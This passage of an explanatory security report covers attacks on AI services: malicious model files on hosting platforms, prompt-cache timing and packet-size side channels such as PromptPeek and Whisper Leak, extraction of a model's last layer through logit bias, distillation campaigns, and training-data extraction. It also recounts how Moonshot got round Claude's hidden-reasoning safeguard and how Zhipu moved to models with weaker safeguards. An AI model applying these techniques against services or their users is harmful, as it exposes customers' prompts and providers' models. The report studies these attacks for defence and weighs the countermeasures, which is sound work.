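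A flaw in the toolkit spreads risk by contagion, and using several GPU clouds doesn't protect a customer if they all run the toolkit. Wiz (2024) notes that Amazon also had to update its container service. An attacker has to exploit the flaw on one platform after another, so platforms that patch quickly may escape, whereas the faulty CrowdStrike file hit its users all at once.

Similar problems continued to appear in 2026. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to its Vertex AI platform. The software chose a predictable name for the storage area that received the upload and did not check who owned it. An outsider could therefore intercept a customer's upload, replace the model with a hostile one, and run code on the systems that served that customer's model. The attack relied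 on the victim's own upload, whereas in the earlier Wiz tests the attacker had to upload a model. Google has fixed the flaw.

### What criminals have done

The platform tests show what an attacker could have reached, and there is no sign that criminals reached it before the researchers did. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited its weakness, and Wiz says that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP. In the public record for the second NVIDIA flaw, MITRE's *CVE 2025 23266*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, a day after Wiz published the details, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

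Malicious files in public model libraries are a better-documented threat. Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets on a copy of Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Only 6,578 of the datasets came with a loading script, a small program that prepares the data, and 9 of those scripts were malicious, about one in 730.

These figures include some harmless demonstrations by researchers. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* likewise reports that many flagged models on Hugging Face appeared to come from a South Korean research network. But a research label does not guarantee that a model is harmless, since ten models from one account were marked "for research use" and still opened connections that gave an outsider remote control. One dataset script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server, which is hard to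 explain as research. The scan may also have missed files, because there was no reliable collection of known malicious models to test it against.

Most of these files threatened the person who downloaded them, whereas Wiz's uploads threatened the platform's other customers. The same kind of file can threaten either, depending on where it runs. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved a malicious dataset.

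### What each protection would have stopped

Safe file formats add little computing overhead, but somebody has to convert the old models and update the software that loads them. Hugging Face developed Safetensors and recommends it, but continued to support pickle because so many people used it. The company said that supporting pickle burdened its engineering and security teams, and that it might eventually drop the format. A ban on pickle would have blocked Wiz's altered GPT-2. Accepting only formats with no known way to run code would also have kept out all 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. The dataset scripts need a different remedy, and Hugging Face planned to stop running them unless the user explicitly agreed.

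Scanning lets people keep their existing files, but it produces many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' scan flagged 4,639 suspicious elements, of which 91% were uses of one common Python function, and the researchers found no malicious use among them. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a stricter method, which lets a pickle file use only components on an approved list. This can block new attacks, but it will also reject unusual legitimate models until somebody extends the list. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service that works with Hugging Face, uses language models to explain what suspicious code does. None of these methods helps if the platform runs the file despite a warning, as Hugging Face did. They are also of limited use for training jobs, where unfamiliar code is normal.

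Giving each tenant a virtual machine puts a stronger barrier behind the container. The main drawback is likely to be idle hardware. If 20 tenants each keep a GPU busy for 3% of the day, one shared GPU could in principle serve them all, but giving each tenant its own would take 20. Stronger isolation need not slow the model much. Zhou and colleagues cite tests in which confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs added less than 7% overhead to most queries. Some platforms use gVisor, a Google product that places an extra layer between the container and the kernel. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend it, but Wiz confirmed that the first NVIDIA flaw affected gVisor too.

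Narrow credentials limit what an intruder can do after breaking in. A server's key should give access only to what that server needs, and internal services should require a login even from inside the network. These changes take staff time and can break systems that relied on the broader access, but they need no extra GPUs. The table shows how the protections apply to the weaknesses that Wiz found.

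| Weakness | Safe file formats | Virtual machine per tenant | Narrow credentials and internal logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: server credentials within a model's reach | Block the hostile model | Little help if the credentials stay broad | Contain the intruder |
| Hugging Face Spaces: shared store of applications | No effect | Little help | Prevent overwriting |
| Replicate: shared network connection and queue | No effect | Little help if the trusted program runs in the same machine | Contain the intruder if each login covers one tenant |
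| SAP: internal services without passwords | No effect | Little help | Prevent most of the access |
| NVIDIA toolkit: escape from the container | No effect | Contains the intruder if the toolkit runs inside the virtual machine | Protect other servers, but not neighbours on the same one |

A platform that accepts containers or training jobs therefore needs both virtual machines and narrow credentials. Narrowing credentials is more urgent, because it would have limited the damage in every one of these tests and requires no new hardware. Customers usually can't check either protection, but they can give the platform keys that grant access only to the data a job needs, and cancel those keys when the job ends.

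## Reading other customers' prompts from timing and packet size

The Wiz researchers had to take control of part of a platform before they could reach other customers' data, but two other methods need no break-in. An attacker can check a guess about another customer's prompt by measuring how quickly the service answers, or infer a conversation's topic from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. Security researchers call such leaks side channels because the information escapes through a by-product of the computation rather than its output.

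### How response time confirms a guess

Before a language model writes its first word, it processes the whole prompt. For each token, it computes intermediate results that depend only on that token and the tokens before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens therefore produce the same results for that part. A service with a prompt cache keeps these results and, when a new prompt begins the same way, computes only the rest.

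*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that serving software usually finds stored results by a label computed only from the text. Unless the provider keeps each tenant's results separate, any tenant whose prompt begins with the same words as another's gets a faster answer.

Suppose someone has a text of about 5,000 tokens that may be the standing instructions of the insurer's claims assistant, and wants to know whether it is genuine. They open an ordinary account with the same provider, send the text, and ask for a one-token answer, so that almost all the response time is spent processing the prompt. The times in this table are invented.

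| Prompt that the attacker sends | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens of random text | 620 ms |
| Another 5,000 tokens of random text | 590 ms |
| The suspected instructions | 210 ms |
| The same instructions with a different first word | 605 ms |

A fast answer suggests that somebody recently sent the same instructions as the attacker, but it doesn't reveal who. The attacker can't confirm this by repeating the measurement, because the first attempt put the text into the cache and any later attempt would be fast anyway.

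Reading text the attacker doesn't already have is much harder. They would have to start from a known beginning, try many possible next words, keep the one that matches, and repeat. Each correct word saves the model only one more token of work, so the timing difference is tiny.

### What researchers could recover

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account and prompts with the same beginning from another, then compared the second account's response times with those for new text. They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including Microsoft Azure, OpenAI, Fireworks AI and Replicate, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. OpenAI did so on a model that converts text into numbers for searching, while its chat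 model shared a cache only within an organisation.

A test cost at most $8.44, but it used 250 timings of each kind to show that a cache existed, and a single timing is less conclusive. The audit could also miss caches. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, but Gu and colleagues could not detect any difference in speed. They also tried to extract unknown prompts word by word, but failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

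*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that recovers another customer's prompt by observing the order of the answers instead of their speed. It exploits a scheduling rule in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. When requests are waiting, SGLang first processes those whose opening text has the longest match in its cache. The attacker sends a group of identical filler requests, then requests that each guess the next word of the victim's prompt, then more filler. The answer to a correct guess comes back between the two groups of filler, and answers to wrong guesses come back after both. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests the guesses.

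On a server running a Llama 2 model, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts in full without prior knowledge of them. Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but that includes partial recoveries. PromptPeek did worst on prompts from an online marketplace, which contained typos, emojis and odd formatting, recovering only 56 of 180 in full. An attacker who knows the prompt's template needs far fewer guesses. In one fitness prompt, 60 guesses were enough to find the user's sex, age, weight and height.

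These results came from a local server with only one victim sending prompts. When Wu and colleagues simulated more users, the attack recovered shorter pieces with more than about 200 users, because new prompts pushed the old ones out of memory. Each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second. A busy commercial server would presumably clear its cache sooner, unless it moved old results to cheaper storage. The attacker's requests would also have to reach the machine that holds the victim's results. Wu and colleagues left tests on public clouds for future work.

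Other people's traffic also makes timing less reliable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this on a live server with real users. Adding two simulated users cut the average gap between cached and uncached requests from 0.78 to 0.21 standard deviations. In a further experiment, a cached request was faster than an uncached one 65% of the time under normal traffic but only 53% of the time at the worst load, little better than chance. The main experiments used one small model on one machine, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that tests on quiet servers overstate the danger.

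### Resellers undid the providers' repairs

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. The fixes seem to have lasted. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when it tested them directly. But it found sharing at all three when requests went through the default mode of OpenRouter, a reseller that offers many companies' models through one account. For OpenAI the leak was small, at 4.8% of requests.

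A reseller's customers can end up sharing a cache because the reseller usually forwards their requests with its own access key. The provider keeps different accounts apart, but it sees all the reseller's customers as one account. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs that companies use to forward requests, and none gave each customer a separate provider key by default. The paper also tested popular models on OpenRouter in mid-2026. Of 28 models, 12 shared a cache between OpenRouter accounts on at least one route, one did not on the route tested, and 15 gave no clear result or remained untested. On one route, the sharing stopped when each OpenRouter customer supplied their own provider key.

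Sun and colleagues could read the number of cached tokens instead of measuring time. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so they report the number with each answer, and a reseller may pass it on. Using this number avoids most of the noise that makes timing unreliable. Slowing down cached answers, which Gu and colleagues suggested as a possible defence, would not help if the number remained visible.

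Even with exact counts, extracting unknown text took many requests. Sun and colleagues used 258 requests, including checks, to recover eight consecutive words from a test account, with only four possible words per position. With 2,048 possible words per position, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. It is therefore practical for an attacker to confirm that somebody has sent a known document, but reading arbitrary prompts through a reseller is still unproven.

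A reseller can't always keep its customers' caches separate. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with more than 100 customers in one organisation must put some of them in the same workspace.

### What separate caches cost

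Giving each tenant a separate cache stops this leak between tenants, provided that every company along the route keeps the caches separate. Gu and colleagues expected little loss of performance because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning, though this is less true of applications that put the same instructions before every question. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two collections of prompts. About 25% of the cached material in one was reusable between users and 7% within one user's requests, compared with 63% and zero in the other. Separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

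The same paper proposes SafeKV, which shares cached material unless a classifier flags it as sensitive. According to Abu Bakar, SafeKV blocked over 94% of attacks on average and reduced the added delay on one very large model from about 50% to 12%. Its weakness is the classifier, which can look for card and telephone numbers but may not detect that a company's name in a draft contract is secret.

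Sun and colleagues propose sharing only the part of a prompt that the operator has registered as public, such as a coding assistant's published instructions, and keeping everything from the first private word onwards separate. When they replayed 5,713 requests at typical prices, this split raised the cost of input by 1.7% to 2.5%, while complete separation made it 2.29 to 3.14 times as high. The split looks like the better choice for applications with long standard instructions, because it depends on where the text came from rather than on a guess about whether it is sensitive. Operators need to set it up carefully, because any customer data inserted into the public part would also become shareable.

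### How packet sizes reveal word lengths

A chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time because the service sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed overhead. Anyone observing the connection can subtract the overhead to get the length of each token or group.

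Suppose the claims assistant answers "The claim is not covered", and the service's formatting and the encryption together add 150 bytes to each token, a figure invented for this example. Each space counts as part of the token that follows it.

| Packet size | Minus overhead | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 153 bytes | 3 | "The" |
| 156 bytes | 6 | " claim" |
| 153 bytes | 3 | " is" |
| 154 bytes | 4 | " not" |
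| 158 bytes | 8 | " covered" |

The observer sees only the token lengths (3, 6, 3, 4, 8), and many other sentences have the same pattern. But chatbots favour certain phrases, which narrows the possibilities. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn these lengths back into text. It reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, according to Zhou and colleagues. Cloudflare soon began adding text of random length to each token in its AI products.

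### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an attack that infers whether a conversation is about a particular topic, without trying to recover the words. The attack uses the whole pattern of packet sizes and the pauses between them, so it can work even when a provider sends several tokens together.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 hosted models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora for comparison. They then trained three types of classifier on the encrypted traffic, keeping back 20 of the 100 versions to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wording.

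Each classifier's score reflected how many of the target conversations it found and how many of its alarms were correct, with 100% being perfect and about 50% being chance. The results table shows the best classifier scoring above 98% for 12 of the 28 models, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. The score was 100.0% after rounding for Mistral Large, 98.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 91.2% for Claude 3 Haiku and 71.2%, the lowest, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations.

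A real observer would face a harder task, since very few conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the attacker could find 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms, and for eight of those models the attacker could find half.

These projections are much less certain than they look. For several models, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half the targets. One false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would produce that drop, so each test probably contained only about that many ordinary questions. Finding no false alarms in 2,300 conversations is weak evidence of how many there would be in 10,000. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision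 from 100% to less than 5% when the attacker tries to find 20% of the targets. The ordinary questions were also mostly easy to tell apart from the target. A real observer would have to distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax or fraud, and the experiment did not test this specifically.

McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge the uncertainty but expect that real attackers could do better. Results kept improving with more training data on the one model where they tried it, and observing several conversations from the same person would give an attacker more data. Both points are reasonable, so the experiment shows that the leak exists but not how well attackers could use it for mass surveillance.

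### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Padding adds text of random length to each token, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes decoy packets with the real ones. They ran the padding test on Microsoft's hosted service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

| Defence, tested on GPT-4o mini | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
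|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the simulation. Some services that already batched tokens were still vulnerable. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about four tokens at a time, and 82% and 84% against two Google models that sent about 55 at a time.

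The small drop from padding could matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, close to the padded result. By the same rough projection, an attacker trying to catch one in ten of the target conversations at that level would get more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. This supports McDonald and Bar Or's view that padding probably makes the present attack impractical, although a better classifier could change that. Padding also leaves the pauses between packets unchanged.

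McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had made changes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined or did not reply. The scores for the 28 models predate these changes, so they don't describe the same services today.

Customers who build their own applications can often turn off streaming and receive each answer in one piece. This hides the sequence of tokens from an observer, but not the answer's total length or how long it took, and the user waits longer for the first words. The hardware isolation used in confidential computing does not stop the cache leak or the packet leak, because an outsider can still measure response times and packet sizes.

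### Who could use these leaks

Any customer can carry out the cache attack on another customer of the same provider or reseller if their requests share a cache. A competitor could check whether a firm's leaked instructions are in use. The attacker must know the beginning of the prompt, but this can be easy to find. All 17 sets of coding-assistant instructions that Sun and colleagues collected are public and run to more than 1,000 tokens, enough to meet common minimum lengths for caching. But a match identifies the customer only if few customers share the cache or the text names one. The provider can also limit the attacker's requests or investigate the record they leave.

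The packet attack requires an observer on the route between the user and the service, such as an internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. The observer doesn't need an account with the victim's provider to watch the traffic, but does need access to the same model to collect training examples, and a new classifier for each topic. Unlike somebody probing a cache, the observer knows which connection they are watching and may be able to link a topic to a person, which makes the attack more useful to a government looking for dissidents than to a thief looking for passwords.

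These researchers all attacked their own accounts, servers or recorded traffic, and their papers describe no real victims. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that nobody has used the packet attack, because an observer who only records traffic leaves no trace for the provider or the user to find.

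## Copying a model and its training data through its public interface

A customer can use a service's answers to calculate part of the model's weights, train a competing model, or occasionally recover text from the training data. This exposes what belongs to the provider, whereas the cache and packet leaks expose what customers send to the service. These attacks use ordinary requests and don't require the break-in needed to copy the weights directly.

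### Calculating the last layer from the scores

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the service uses them to pick the next token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how to work backwards from the scores to the layer that computes them.

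Before the last layer, the model has turned the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token. Multiplying a row by the hidden state, number by number, and adding the results gives that token's score. In matrix notation this is z = Wh, where z is the list of all the scores. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens but hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

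Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden state of two numbers. An attacker sends three prompts, which produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| pay | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| wait | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| claim | 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

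The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. In every row, the score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 minus the score for prompt 2. Scores for further prompts would also combine the first two columns, with different multipliers, because a hidden state of two numbers can't produce more than two independent columns. The number of independent columns is called the rank. Here the rank is two, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two numbers.

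The columns for prompts 1 and 2 also amount to a copy of the last layer. Together they equal WG, where G is a two-by-two matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker knows WG but neither W nor G. However, G is invertible, meaning that another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes it. A model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹h in place of each hidden state h would give exactly the same scores as the original, because WG × G⁻¹h = Wh.

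Rounding errors make the columns of a real model look slightly independent even when they aren't, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the contributions dropped sharply after the 2,047th.

### What the attack cost, and how providers responded

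Commercial services don't return the model's score for every token. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score by adding a number called a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token the model normally ranked first. To compute the log probabilities within one answer, softmax subtracts the same amount from every token's score, so that amount cancels out when the attacker subtracts one token's log probability from another's. Removing the known bias then leaves the difference between the original scores.

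| OpenAI model | Length of hidden state | Cost of finding the length | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the lengths. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and then deleted it. They estimated that extracting it from the instruct version of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000, and that the chat version would cost four times as much. OpenAI asked them not to publish the length for either version. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the length for gpt-3.5-turbo at about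 4,096, for less than $1,000.

The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 262 million weights, or 0.4%, in the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA. The researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that the method probably can't recover the next layer, because the calculation there isn't a plain matrix multiplication. The last layer has no obvious use to a thief, although the length of the hidden state helps a competitor guess the model's size.

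Google restricted requests that combined logit bias with probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, users noticed that a bias no longer changed which tokens appeared in the list of probabilities, even though the list had grown from five tokens to 20. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

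The restriction increased the number of queries the attack needed but did not prevent it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model outputs that token instead. The bias required shows how far the token's score was below the top score. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when probabilities were available.

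This version still misses one number per prompt, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities or which score is highest. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered that number from rounding. Computers store scores with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Scores of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875, but when carefully chosen biases raise them to about 32, rounding produces a tie for one pair and a clear highest score for the other.

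Chen and Gong needed at most 52 queries to recover a pair of exact scores, and they reconstructed a small model's last layer from token choices alone. They worked with public models and open-source serving software. Their method assumes that the service always picks the highest-scoring token and that identical requests produce identical scores, which may not hold for a busy commercial service. In their tests, subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak.

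### Training a competitor on the answers

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering any of its weights. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades to guide further training. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers from using their models to build competitors.

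In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
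| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, though some of the increase may be due to better detection. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. According to Anthropic, a fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models.

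Anthropic used internet addresses and technical details attached to the requests to attribute the February campaigns. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence could be strong, but outsiders can't check the attributions from Anthropic's descriptions. Anthropic also competes with these companies and advocates limits on chip exports to China.

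According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, who received Claude's answers under Moonshot's or DeepSeek's name. Both companies saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of them, from an engineer working on a system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, exposed internal code and working credentials to Anthropic.

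OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was continuing to "free-ride" on American work, and that Chinese companies reached its models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Lawfare noted that Google reported a much smaller case, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

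DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to a request for comment on the February allegations, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, China again rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

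Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered the April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the accusation. Kratsios promised to share information about such campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese laboratories.

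The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Official backing adds weight to the allegations, but the advisory contains at least one error or unexplained claim. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the release of R1.

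### How much ability a copy acquires

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* said in 2024 that distilling a model was generally no more cost-effective than training one. Earlier experiments had also suggested this. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers because the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style. But their factual accuracy and problem-solving improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

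Later results are more favourable to imitation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. In a fairly direct comparison, the trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error. However, the competition has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to the model's reasoning.

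These findings are compatible. The Berkeley models learned mostly from conversational answers, which don't supply all the facts a weak model lacks. DeepSeek's smaller model could already do a good deal of mathematics and learned from worked solutions, which show a method it can apply to new problems. This would explain why the alleged campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

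Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much their models gained. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", although the company could not quantify them precisely. Measuring them would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the collected answers and one without. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the public evidence does not establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

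### Recovering the training data

Models memorise some of the text they learn from, and an attacker can sometimes make them reproduce it. In the best-known case, from November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it wrote other text instead, some of it copied exactly from its training data. It produced training text at about 150 times the normal rate. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they confirmed by finding the same text in a large collection of web pages.

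That method is now obsolete. It worked because training a model to behave as a helpful assistant makes it less likely to recite the text it has memorised but does not remove that text. A test that uses only normal conversations can therefore still miss memorised text.

An attacker who already has a document can use membership inference to test whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the usual method checks for an unusually high probability, which suggests that the document was in the training data.

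Methods for guessing whether a document was in a model's original training data (pretraining data) usually do little better than chance, as Duan and colleagues found in 2024 when they tested several on open models whose training data was public. If a model trains once on 10 trillion tokens, a document of 1,000 tokens is one ten-billionth of the total and barely changes the weights. Ordinary phrases also occur in many documents, so a model can predict a text well without having trained on it. Some earlier methods had seemed to work because the test documents from outside the training data were newer than those in it, so the methods were partly detecting the date.

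Membership inference can still work on passages that occur many times in the training data, because training repeats them often enough for the model to memorise them. Poor average performance therefore doesn't show that every document is safe.

Fine-tuning data is more exposed. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 2,000 claim files. Each file makes up one two-thousandth of the data, and the model sees it three times during training. An attacker with access to both the fine-tuned model and the original can also compare them. A text that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the original does was probably in the insurer's files, or closely resembles something that was.

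Anyone who can use an insurer's AI assistant can try to extract its training data, including policyholders if the insurer puts the assistant on its website. They could type the beginning of a standard claim letter and see whether the model completes it with somebody's details. Even confirming that a claimant's file was in the training data can be sensitive. If the insurer fine-tuned the model only on suspected fraud cases, it would reveal that the claimant was suspected of fraud.

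### What the protections can do

Per-account rate limits slow down an attacker who has only one account. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would take up to 400 million queries. At 1,000 queries a minute, one account would need about nine months, but 24,000 accounts could finish in 17 minutes. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could send, so a provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together. It could also limit the number of biased requests for each prompt, but it would have to track prompts across all its customers to enforce this, which creates a privacy risk.

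Identity checks make each additional account harder to get. Anthropic requires them when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. The checks do little against an attacker who uses a verified customer's stolen key, and nothing against one who buys saved conversations. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax secretly set up its own reseller to collect them. Identity checks also require honest customers to provide more personal information.

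Restricting outputs works well against last-layer extraction, because few customers need logit bias and probabilities in the same request. It works less well against distillation, because the answers customers pay for are also the training material. Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and replaces the full text with a coded reference. Moonshot got around this by giving the reference to Claude in a new session and having it restore the full reasoning. Changing earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this in a more recent model.

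One company's restrictions may also just shift copying to other models. Zhipu stopped trying to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, because the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil their training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Providers would need a low rate of false alarms for this to be fair to paying customers. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks, so claims about how well these measures work deserve some caution.

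Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. It protects the training data but has no effect on last-layer extraction or distillation. Adding or removing a record may change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. To enforce this limit, developers cap each record's effect on the weights at every training step, then add random noise. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

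If δ is zero and a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, an attacker's guess can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.97% when it is 8. Real attacks usually do worse than this limit, so a model with an ε of 8 may still resist them, but the guarantee alone provides almost no protection at that value. The guarantee is also weaker for a claimant with several files. If each file has an ε of 1, the combined value for ten files is 10.

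The noise makes a model less accurate, especially when the dataset is small and has fewer records to average it out. Models trained on customers' fine-tuning sets therefore lose the most accuracy, although those sets most need the protection. The insurer would often do better to leave personal details out of the fine-tuning data. Its application can fetch a claim file when a handler needs it and check that the handler is allowed to see it, but it can't make that check for details the model has memorised.

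## Assistants connected to company data: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesloft Drift in 2025

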